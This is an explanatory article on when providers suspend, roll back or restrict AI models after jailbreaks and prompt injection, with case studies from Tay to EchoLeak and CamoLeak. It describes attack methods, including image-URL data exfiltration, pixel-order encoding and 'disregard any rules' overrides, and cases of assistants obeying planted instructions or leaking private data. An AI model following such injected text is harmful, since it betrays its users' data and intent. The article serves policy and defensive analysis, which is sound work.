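# Suspending access to AI models after jailbreaks and prompt-injection attacks

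## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the ways to withdraw an AI system

Suspending an AI model means temporarily withdrawing it from all its users or a group of them. Some suspensions follow an ordinary fault, while others follow a security failure in which someone gets past the safeguards of a system already in public use. After a security failure, the provider or a government has to decide how much of the system to withdraw, from whom and for how long. In June 2026, for example, a US government order led Anthropic to take its model Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days.

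Most of the systems involved are large language models, programs that extend a given text by predicting one small piece (a token) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. They also add further layers of defence around the model, including an important one called a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Attackers get past or around these defences with jailbreaks and prompt injection. The two are easy to confuse, and the difference matters when choosing a response.

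### Who attacks and who gets hurt

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does something its safeguards should prevent, and the attacker is the person typing the prompt. In a hypothetical example, a school gives its pupils an AI maths tutor that is meant to explain methods without giving final answers. A pupil asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer sheet aloud, and the tutor writes the play, answers included. The pupil has found a phrasing that the tutor's training did not cover, without breaking into the system.

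The US standards institute, NIST (2025), divides manual jailbreaks of this kind into two families. Role-play belongs to the first, "competing objectives", where the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. The second family exploits gaps in the safety training. An attacker writes the request in a cipher or a less common language that the model can read but that its refusal training didn't cover.

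Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as instructions. It is indirect when it arrives inside something the model reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or a file. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it, and the model does. The candidate never had access to the recruiter's software. The recruiter, the legitimate user, gets a worthless score and probably never learns why.

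The same trick can do more damage with AI agents, which click, type and send messages on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on the company's own browser agent. An automated attacker that OpenAI had built planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions in it, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

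The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in an indirect injection. NIST likewise attributes jailbreaks to the system's primary user and indirect injections to a third party. OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of software vulnerabilities are a common reference for security teams, instead treats jailbreaking as essentially a subset of prompt injection, according to the trade publication SC Media. The software developer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, disagrees under the headline "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definitions, in which injection is an attack on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attack on the model's own safety filters.

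OWASP has a point, because both attacks have the same underlying cause. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside document as one run of text, and nothing in the model marks which part has authority over the rest. Attackers exploited a similar weakness in older software through SQL injection, typing database commands into forms meant for names or addresses. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database could never run the data as commands. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token.

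Research from June 2026, which Willison summarised that month, supports this. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models identify the speaker largely by writing style. When the researchers reworded planted text so that it no longer resembled a model's internal notes but kept its meaning, the average success rate of their attacks fell from 61% to 10%.

Willison's distinction is more useful, though, for anyone deciding on a suspension. News reports and company statements use the terms loosely, so it helps to check who wrote the attack and who was harmed by it. Banning the account makes sense after a jailbreak, but not after an indirect injection, when the account in the logs belongs to the victim.

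### Universal jailbreaks, narrow jailbreaks and why neither goes away

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a user can apply repeatedly to get accurate, harmful help through a process of many steps, rather than a single toxic reply.

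Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak do not match exactly, so two officials could agree on every fact about a jailbreak and still disagree about whether it is universal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives as its example the "Do Anything Now" text from ChatGPT's early days, which worked on questions about hacking, weapons and sexual content. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* uses the word for a method that unblocks a wide range of hacking abilities, even if it does not work on other subjects. "Universal" also does not mean that the technique works on other companies' models, for which NIST uses the word "transferable".

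Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. Classifiers sometimes misjudge whether a request is dangerous, in both directions. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier to err towards caution, so it also refuses a band of requests that are very likely harmless, which the company calls the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to something inside this margin and nothing worse. The safeguard has still failed, but the attacker has gained something the provider would not much mind giving away.

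CNAS gives the theoretical reason why no safeguard can stop every attack. A model or classifier learns the border between allowed and forbidden from examples, so it learns only an approximation. Better examples make the border more accurate, but there are always more possible phrasings than examples, and some will be misclassified.

According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer does not provide a full set of instructions, but the calculation shows why providers also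 watch for repeated attempts and close accounts.

According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that one of its defences had yielded no universal jailbreak after more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts. The next month, UK AISI published an automated method that refines an attack using only the target's responses, and in April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute has tested. It also compares two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request.

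It seems better, then, to measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks by how much an attacker would have to spend. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, which would deter a casual attacker but not an organized criminal group.

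Anthropic writes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will never be fully solved. If the existence of a jailbreak were enough to justify suspending a model, every model on the market could be suspended. The decision therefore has to depend on what a particular jailbreak lets people do and what else the provider could do about it.

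### From a banned account to a deleted model

Providers have many options short of switching a model off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was an early attempt to set them out in order. It lists measures from blocking individual users to destroying the model, and builds on a list that Toby Shevlane and colleagues drew up the same year. The table arranges the main options roughly from mildest to strongest.

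| Response | What the provider does | Who loses by it | What stays open to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Closes the accounts behind an attack | The banned users | New accounts, and other people who know the technique |
| Classifier patch | Retrains the safety classifier to catch the technique | Users whose harmless requests look similar | Variants that the patch misses |
| Function removal | Switches off one ability, such as displaying images | Users who rely on that ability | Attacks through the remaining functions |
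| Rollback | Replaces a release with an earlier or cleaned version | Users of the newer features | Flaws that the older version shares |
| Verified access | Serves only users whose identity or purpose it has checked | Everyone else | Stolen or misused verified accounts |
| Suspension | Withdraws the whole service for a time | All users, or a whole class of them | Other models and services |
| Deletion | Destroys the model and its copies | All users, permanently | Other models, and any copy that has leaked |

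The order is approximate, because removing a function that most customers pay for can disrupt them more than rolling back a release they haven't got used to. O'Brien and colleagues also include measures that don't fit a single category in the table, such as capping the number of prompts per hour or banning use of the model in high-stakes settings. They expect providers to combine measures. For instance, a company could cap use for everyone except the emergency services.

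One of their invented scenarios shows how a provider might move from mild to strong measures in a single incident. Attackers use a leaked rival model to produce attacks faster than a company can patch its filters, and the company's model begins giving out dangerous biological information. The company's systems automatically remove the users they catch. When the company realises that many attacks are going undetected, it considers keeping the service open only to approved customers. It decides against this because the attackers could hack into approved accounts and continue, so it withdraws the model completely. It then trains its defences against the leaked model before restoring service.

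O'Brien and colleagues warn that a full shutdown is more likely than a targeted measure to break software that other firms have built on the model. It also drives those firms to competitors, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. A careful company may hesitate to act if it expects a careless one to take its customers. The researchers recommend that providers write the possibility of restrictions into contracts and prepare fallback systems. Their scheme assumes that the provider controls access. Most of these measures are largely unenforceable once people can download a model and run it on their own machines.

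The kind of attack narrows the choice of measure. Removing a function is often the natural response to an indirect injection, because the damage depends on what the system can do with the planted instruction. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker who controls the text also controls every tool the model can use. A mail assistant that can summarise messages but not send them will still misread a planted email, but it can't send mail in the user's name. A jailbreak may leave no single function to remove, since the attacker often wants only the answer.

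Some useful responses do not involve changing or withdrawing the model. CNAS suggests that if a jailbreak gives more people the means to attack computer systems, a government can help the likely targets strengthen their defences.

### Weighing the harm averted against the cost

A suspension is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. The harm it prevents is easy to overstate, because attackers whose tool disappears can look for another one. Substitution is the name for that move, whether to another model, another account or another route. The test therefore has three quantities:

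- H is the harm that would have come through the system during the suspension.
- U is the share of that harm that cannot move to a substitute.
- C is the loss to legitimate users over the same period.

The harm averted is H × U, and the suspension passes the test if H × U is greater than C.

To apply the test with invented numbers, suppose a provider takes a model offline for ten days. Attackers with a jailbreak would have done $20 million of damage through the model in that time. The model's two million legitimate users each lose an average of 50 cents a day, or $10 million in total over the ten days.

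Suppose first that substitution is easy because several rival models will answer the same requests. Then 95% of the damage happens anyway, so U is 0.05. The suspension averts $20 million × 0.05, or $1 million, of harm but costs $10 million.

Now suppose that no other model or tool can do what the jailbroken one does, so U is 1 and the suspension averts the full $20 million of harm. With the same jailbreak, the same users and the same ten days offline, the world is now $10 million better off. The break-even point for these figures is a U of 0.5, so the suspension does more good than harm if more than half of the harm could not be done with another model or tool.

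The value of U depends heavily on the kind of attack. A jailbreaker usually wants a particular output and can use any model that produces it. Anthropic's July 2026 draft method for rating jailbreaks therefore measures capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak gives attackers beyond the tools they already have. Someone who plants instructions for a mail assistant wants access to the user's mailbox, and a different model won't help unless it can access the same mailbox. Suspending the assistant may therefore prevent nearly all of the harm, at least until the attacker finds another way into the account.

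Legitimate users can switch to another model too, so C should count only what they lose even if they switch. Switching may well be harder for them than for attackers. A criminal who needs one answer can try another chatbot in a minute, while a company that has built its software around one model may need weeks to rebuild and test that software on another.

A suspension that is justified at first can stop being justified as it goes on. In the earlier case with no substitute, engineers might finish a fully effective patch after two days. A suspension that ends then averts $4 million of damage at a cost of $2 million, so it passes the test. If the provider stays offline for all ten days, the cost rises to $10 million but the harm averted is still $4 million, because the patch alone would have stopped the attacks from the third day.

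H is the hardest number to estimate. Usually nobody knows how many people have the technique or what they mean to do with it, and the estimate may depend on a small chance of something terrible. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $20 billion in damage has the same expected value as a certain loss of $20 million, though many people would pay more to avoid the small chance of the larger loss. Severity scales are partly an attempt to make this guess more systematic. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported one such scale in November, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum. For a jailbreak, U is easier to check, because the provider can put the same requests to rival models and see which of them answer.

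## Early chatbots switched off or restricted after users manipulated them, 2016 to 2024

The first companies to withdraw chatbots did so mostly out of embarrassment. Between 2016 and early 2024, Microsoft, the parcel firm DPD and a supplier of software to car dealers each switched off or restricted a bot after users got it to write things the company did not want. The unwanted output stopped, but how strongly these cases support suspension depends on what the bots would otherwise have gone on to do and who was worse off without them.

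### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated the online style of a 19-year-old American, and Microsoft told users it would get smarter the more they talked to it. A similar Microsoft bot in China, XiaoIce, already had about 40 million users, and the company wanted to see how such a bot would do in a very different culture.

Within hours Tay was praising Hitler, blaming Jews for the 9/11 attacks and calling feminism a disease. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study, Microsoft first deleted the worst tweets. When that wasn't enough, the company took Tay offline, less than 16 hours after launch. In a statement reproduced in NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse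 Tay's commenting skills.

A blogger at Exploring Possibility Space (2016) used tweets and threads on the message board 4chan to piece together how users manipulated Tay. The result differs from the usual explanation, that Tay learned racism from the people who talked to it. Users of the board began baiting Tay at 11:00 but, by this account, did no lasting damage in the first few hours. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. The blogger first assumed that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's vocabulary, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples of Tay reusing them and finding none.

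Tay also produced some offensive posts that nobody had dictated. When asked about the comedian Ricky Gervais, it wrote a garbled sentence that mentioned Hitler. This looks like an ordinary malfunction, in which the program strung together words that often appear near each other. Microsoft had built in some protection, such as a fixed reply on at least one heated topic, but NPR reported that Tay apparently lacked the list of banned words that chatbots usually have.

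If the blogger is right, Microsoft could have stopped most of the worst posts by removing one command, but the company has never confirmed that account. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote of a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not describe the vulnerability, as BBC News noted in *Tay*. Staff watching thousands of tweets go out on the first day may not have known which part of the system was at fault, so switching off the whole bot was sensible, especially since nobody yet depended on it.

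Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users, but Tay came back within a week. Reuters reported in *Microsoft chatbot returns to life, spews spam* (2016) that staff had accidentally activated it on Twitter during testing, and that it had sent hundreds of accounts the same message, telling people they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft took Tay down again and released a different chatbot, Zo, that December.

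Tay had the most potential of these bots to hurt people other than its owner, because it posted in public and its abuse could reach people who had never spoken to it. It would have posted more abuse for as long as the account stayed live.

### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft's next well-known problem was with Bing Chat, a far more capable system that it opened in preview in February 2023. The search assistant ran on a language model from OpenAI. Users soon got it to disclose its internal code name, Sydney, and its hidden instructions, the text a developer places before every conversation to set a bot's behaviour. Long conversations also went wrong in stranger ways. GeekWire reported that one unsettled the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose so much that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

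Extracting the instructions was plainly manipulation, but the long chats are harder to classify. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of blog posts for early users, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. The company thought very long sessions confused the model. A bad reply might therefore come from a user trying to cause one, the model getting confused, or both. Microsoft's testers had missed the problem because they seldom held long or intricate chats, according to gHacks' *More Chatting, More Learning*.

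*Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reported on the morning of 17 February that the company was considering limits. Microsoft imposed them the same day, allowing each user 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start a new topic.

Microsoft's limit on Bing chats was much milder than the treatment of Tay, and resembles the caps on prompts that O'Brien and colleagues list among the responses short of a shutdown. According to Microsoft, the vast majority of users found their answer within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. But Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media, and Microsoft acknowledged that many users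 had asked for longer chats to return.

Microsoft began loosening Bing Chat's limits four days after imposing them, raising them to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. It also promised to stop counting ordinary searches towards the daily total, so the original cap had left some people with fewer chats than it appeared to allow. The daily limit rose to 100 on 24 February, and on 8 March the limits became 10 per session and 120 per day, according to Digital Trends. By the end of March they were 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

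By the end of March the limit was 20, above the 15 questions at which Microsoft had said the trouble began, so the cap could no longer have been what kept most long chats in order. Microsoft had also been repairing the system. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* links an earlier increase to a new tagging method that helps the model distinguish the user's input, the search results and its own previous replies. The tags partly fix the weakness that jailbreaks and prompt injection share. gHacks took the higher limit as a sign that they were working. That is plausible, but Microsoft was changing the model and the limits during the same weeks, so it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributed.

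The Bing limits are still the best early example of a restriction that gave developers time to fix a problem. They did much less to protect the hidden instructions, because extracting those doesn't require a long conversation, and no limit could make them secret again once users had published them.

### Two customer-service bots, December 2023 and January 2024

By late 2023 ordinary businesses were putting language models on their websites. A Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, used a chatbot from Fullpath. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) traces the trouble to Chris White, a musician and software engineer who was looking at cars there one Saturday in December. White asked the bot for some computer code to see whether it would stick to cars, and it wrote the code.

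Screenshots spread and other people joined in. According to The Decoder, one user posed as a dealership manager and talked the bot into a discount, and another got it to confirm the sale of a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Business Insider noted that the one-dollar deal was not legally binding.

On the Sunday, Fullpath received an automatic alert about unusual traffic, and its staff quickly shut down the bot on that one site. The chief executive estimated that several hundred dealers were using the company's chatbots, and Fullpath left the others running. It released an update that identifies and bans pranksters. In a statement printed in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, Fullpath claimed that the bot had "thwarted every attempt" that weekend and never shared dealership data. The screenshots contradict the first claim, unless the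 company meant only attempts to obtain data. But Business Insider looked at some of the logs and found that the bot had often refused silly requests, so the viral examples exaggerate how easily users could manipulate it.

A month later, DPD disabled its support chatbot after it swore at a customer. Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, was using the chatbot to trace a missing Ikea parcel. It could not find the parcel or put him through to a person, so he began playing with it. According to ITV News's *DPD disable AI chatbot after it swears at customer* (2024), Beauchamp asked for a poem about a chatbot that couldn't do anything, and it wrote about how useless DPD's chatbot was, though he hadn't mentioned DPD. He also asked it to swear. It first replied that it was supposed to be polite, but swore after he told it to disregard any rules.

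Beauchamp posted the results on X on 18 January 2024. One post drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to BBC News' *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. By the next day DPD had disabled the AI part of the chat, but customers could still reach human operators by telephone and WhatsApp. The firm's statement attributed the behaviour to an error after a system update the day before, not to the customer, and said the AI element had run successfully for years.

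The Decoder argued that Beauchamp had not needed any special trick, which suggested that DPD had attached a language model to its chat without safeguards. The exchange supports this for the poem, which came from an ordinary request that a properly configured support bot would have declined. But the bot did have a rule against swearing, and Beauchamp's prompts got it to ignore the rule, so that part was a jailbreak, though a weak one. In either case, the update may explain why the system failed so suddenly after years without incident.

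The chatbot seemed to be back online by Monday 22 January, according to *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

### Whether switching them off did much good

Closing these bots prevented nearly all further harm, even though users could turn to other chatbots, because the harm depended on the company's name being attached to the output. Anyone could have asked ChatGPT for a rude poem about DPD, but the poem was funny only because DPD's own bot had written it. Similarly, a promise of a one-dollar car is worth posting only if it comes from a car dealer.

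The loss to users was also small. Tay was a free experiment, withdrawn in less than a day. DPD's customers could phone, car buyers could talk to a salesperson, and most Bing users rarely needed more than five questions in a chat. No other firm is reported to have built its software on these bots. When users lose this little, weighing the harm averted against their loss favors withdrawal even if it prevents almost no harm.

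DPD's shutdown may have prevented very little. Word had already spread before the firm switched off the AI, and doing so could not remove the screenshots. The shutdown itself drew coverage, including an ITV News headline. It did stop other customers from producing more material over the weekend. Microsoft gained more from closing Tay, because Tay itself was publishing the abuse.

Fullpath switched off the chatbot at Watsonville and patched those at other dealers, which allows a rough comparison of the two responses. After the weekend, a writer for The Autopian asked the chatbot at another Chevrolet dealer to sell a new car for a dollar, and it refused. This was only one attempt, and the crowd had gathered at Watsonville rather than there, but the refusal is slight evidence that an update and some bans might have been enough at Watsonville too.

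Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose chatbot picked up racist language from one hostile user within a day or two. The developer kept it running, and some months later it was much less racist, though it still occasionally produced offensive remarks. A hobbyist can tolerate that, but Microsoft could hardly have let Tay keep posting for months in the hope of a similar improvement.

Public ridicule is an unreliable guide to which chatbots need switching off. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) discusses the DPD affair alongside a case in which Air Canada's chatbot advised a customer named Moffatt based on a policy that did not exist. Moffatt had not manipulated the chatbot, which had simply malfunctioned. The airline refused to honour the advice and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected the argument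 and found for Moffatt. Having to sue an airline is worse than anything that happened to Beauchamp in the DPD case. A wrong answer about company policy is also much less likely to go viral than a chatbot that swears, so a company that waits for viral screenshots before acting could leave that kind of fault uncorrected for a long time.

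## Coding and office assistants: pulling a release or removing one function

An assistant that can read a mailbox or run commands on a programmer's computer can do far more damage than a chatbot that swears. People also rely on it for their work, so switching it off disrupts them more. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, the providers kept their assistants running after learning of a serious flaw. Amazon replaced a bad release, Microsoft repaired its service and GitHub removed a function, while xAI left a reported leak open for at least eleven weeks. None of the four cases has any known victims, though the evidence for this is stronger in some than in others.

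### Amazon's compromised release, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. The free extension had nearly one million installs, according to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025). In July 2025, an outsider added code to the extension that would prompt the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon released the altered extension as version 1.84.0.

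The extension's code is public, and anyone can propose a change to it. According to AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud computing division, its automated build system ran a change proposed by the intruder, which extracted an access credential from the build machine's memory. The credential had more permissions than it should have, which let the intruder alter the extension's code directly. The case is an unusual prompt injection because the instruction arrived inside Amazon's own software, so a filter that checks web pages and emails for planted text would have missed it.

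According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS revoked and replaced the credential, then removed the malicious code, then released version 1.85.0. The bulletin doesn't date those steps, but Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* recovers most of the times from public logs. The table combines both sources.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
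|---|---|
| 13 July, evening | The intruder adds the malicious code |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon's developers take the code out |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | The news site 404 Media breaks the story |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its bulletin (still 23 July in Seattle) |

According to these logs, the compromised version was the newest for about 31 hours. Press accounts differ on two dates. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* dates the bulletin to 19 July, but AWS's page and SC Media give 23 July. Particle.news' *Amazon Bolsters Q Extension Security After Malicious Prompt Injection* dates version 1.85.0 to 24 July. That date seems inconsistent with the logs and with AWSInsider's report that an AWS spokesperson recommended the new version in 404 Media's original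 article.

The malicious code failed because of a syntax error, a mistake in the grammar of a program. NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the most precise account. The code ran when a user opened the extension, but the error broke its call to the assistant, so the instruction to delete things never reached it. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, also concludes that the code ran on users' machines and failed because of a typo.

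The intruder claimed to have made the mistake on purpose, and SC Media quotes the hacker as calling the wiper "designed to be defective". 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater". The claim may be true or an excuse for a blunder, but either way Amazon's own checks did not protect the users.

### What pulling a release leaves behind

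AWS removed version 1.84.0 from its distribution channels. This stopped new installations, but AWS could not delete the copies that people already had. In its bulletin, it therefore asked customers to remove every installation of 1.84.0 and any copies that other developers had adapted from it. Visual Studio Code normally updates extensions automatically, but a computer that is offline or set to manual updates keeps the old version.

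Amazon released a clean version on 19 July but published its bulletin more than four days later, on the evening of the day the story broke. McLaughlin wrote in The Information that if the hacker was testing whether Amazon would own up, AWS failed. The delay did no known harm because the hacker's code could not work, but it would have mattered a great deal if the code had worked. AWS's advice to customers also became firmer. The spokesperson had offered 1.85.0 only as an added precaution, whereas the bulletin, as updated on 25 July, told customers to stop using the old version.

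Suspending the assistant would have prevented no harm here, because the planted code did not work. If it had worked, a suspension could have protected machines whose owners never updated, which pulling the release could not do. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the planted text asked the AI to produce the deletion commands, so the installed copies would have been harmless without a working assistant. Amazon might have achieved the same protection with less disruption by refusing any request that contained the planted text, which it knew word for word.

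Neither measure would have helped if the intruder had planted ordinary malicious code, which needs no AI to delete files. The hacker told 404 Media that the access would have allowed much worse damage, which seems right. The more important repair was therefore to the credential and the build system, and it took more than one attempt. Wiz later demonstrated a related weakness in AWS's build system, after which AWS (2026) replaced more credentials and audited its other open-source projects. AWS found no sign that anyone else had used the weakness.

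### EchoLeak and Microsoft's server-side fix

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could steal that material with a single email to the employee, a flaw they called EchoLeak. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes it as the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in commercial use, though the researchers did the extracting.

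The attack works roughly as follows. The email reads like normal business text but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about a project, Copilot retrieves the email along with other documents that look relevant. It follows the instructions and writes an answer that includes an image, with confidential details in the image's web address. The employee's software automatically requests that address to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker. The employee doesn't click on anything and sees, at most, a broken image.

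Microsoft had three defences: a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites from which images could load. Aim found a gap in each. The approved list included a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from other sites.

Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the whole repair process took five months, which he considered very long for a flaw like this. Microsoft tried a fix in April, he said, and then found further problems in May. The process was slow partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about a new kind of vulnerability. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May, and Aim published on 11 June.

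Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the fix reached every customer at once. Unlike Amazon with its extension, Microsoft had no old copies to find.

Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected its customers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also records no known exploitation. A lack of customer complaints would be weak evidence by itself, because the email could also instruct Copilot not to mention where its instructions came from. Microsoft's statement is better evidence because the company can examine its own servers, but it also has an obvious interest in reporting that no customers were affected.

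Suspending Copilot in January would have been expensive, because more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024 and would have gone months without it. It would have prevented theft only if somebody else had found the same flaw during those months, which was possible but not very likely. Aim needed about three months to work out its attack on Copilot, although the general method was already known, and Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, had seen similar leaks in a dozen products.

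As a less disruptive stopgap, Microsoft could have stopped Copilot from displaying images while the engineers worked. That would have ended the automatic version of the attack. An easier variant, in which the employee has to click a link in the answer, would still have worked unless Microsoft had removed links too.

### GitHub removes images from Copilot Chat

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, did use that remedy. Its assistant, Copilot Chat, answers questions about a project and has the same access as the person asking, including to private code. In June 2025 a researcher at Legit Security hid instructions in an invisible comment on a proposed code change. The company's *CamoLeak* reports that when another user asked Copilot Chat about the change, the assistant read the comment, searched that user's private projects and leaked what it found. In one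 demonstration, it leaked a description of an unfixed security hole.

Willison described a similar earlier leak through Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, which GitHub fixed by blocking images from untrusted sites. The 2025 attack got around that kind of rule by using GitHub's own image service, which fetches outside pictures for display. GitHub allows only addresses it has approved in advance, so the attacker can't write stolen text into a new one. The researcher instead prepared a set of approved addresses and had Copilot Chat choose among them.

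An attacker can steal text just by seeing which approved images the victim's browser loads. In a simplified example with two images, each load answers one yes-or-no question. Seven answers can identify any one of 128 characters, so a 20-character password needs 140 loads. If the images are single transparent pixels, the victim sees nothing. Checking each address for stolen text doesn't help, because the text is encoded in the order of the requests.

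GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* dates the change to 14 August, and Legit Security confirms that the flaw was closed by then. According to the software company MintMCP, the public learned of the problem on 8 October. MintMCP called the fix blunt because users lost a useful feature, but the loss seems modest, since Copilot Chat could still explain and write code. Legit Security had tested the attack on its own private project and mentions no victims.

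Shutting down Copilot Chat from 14 August would have stopped this leak no better than removing images did, and users would have lost far more. A suspension could have helped only during the two months or so between the report and the fix, and even then GitHub could have removed images sooner instead.

### Why the model stays open to manipulation

Removing a function works against leaks because a leak needs three things at once, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the leak. An office assistant is not much use without access to private data, and it can't summarise a customer's email if it ignores all outside text, so the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to give up.

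But the model still can't reliably distinguish a stranger's instructions from its user's. Legit Security also got Copilot Chat to recommend a malicious software package to another user, and removing images doesn't prevent that.

Providers that only restrict how data can leave a product often have to fix the problem again. In 2025 researchers showed that an email could make ChatGPT's research agent send private data from a connected Gmail account to an outside address, an attack called ShadowLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes no evidence of a campaign against real users. OpenAI's fix, made in early August, stopped the agent from building new web addresses. The security firm Radware then supplied ready-made addresses for the agent to choose from, much as in the GitHub attack, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. OpenAI responded by restricting which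 links from emails the agent could open. This is another case of substitution, but here the attackers moved to a different route within the same product.

A provider can also keep a function but make the user approve each use. AWS did this for a separate group of flaws in Amazon Q, where a planted instruction could get the assistant to run certain commands without the user's approval. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), updates on 17 and 29 July 2025 made the assistant ask first. Users lose much less than if the commands were removed, but the protection depends on their reading each request before approving it. A busy programmer who sees dozens a day may stop reading them.

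Copilot was still vulnerable after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. In August 2026, researchers showed another attack that made it leak a password from a user's inbox, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). The article compares such fixes to putting a guard rail on a dangerous bend instead of rebuilding the road. The comparison is fair, but these fixes do prevent harm, and nobody yet knows how to remove the underlying weakness.

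### The Grok leak that stayed open

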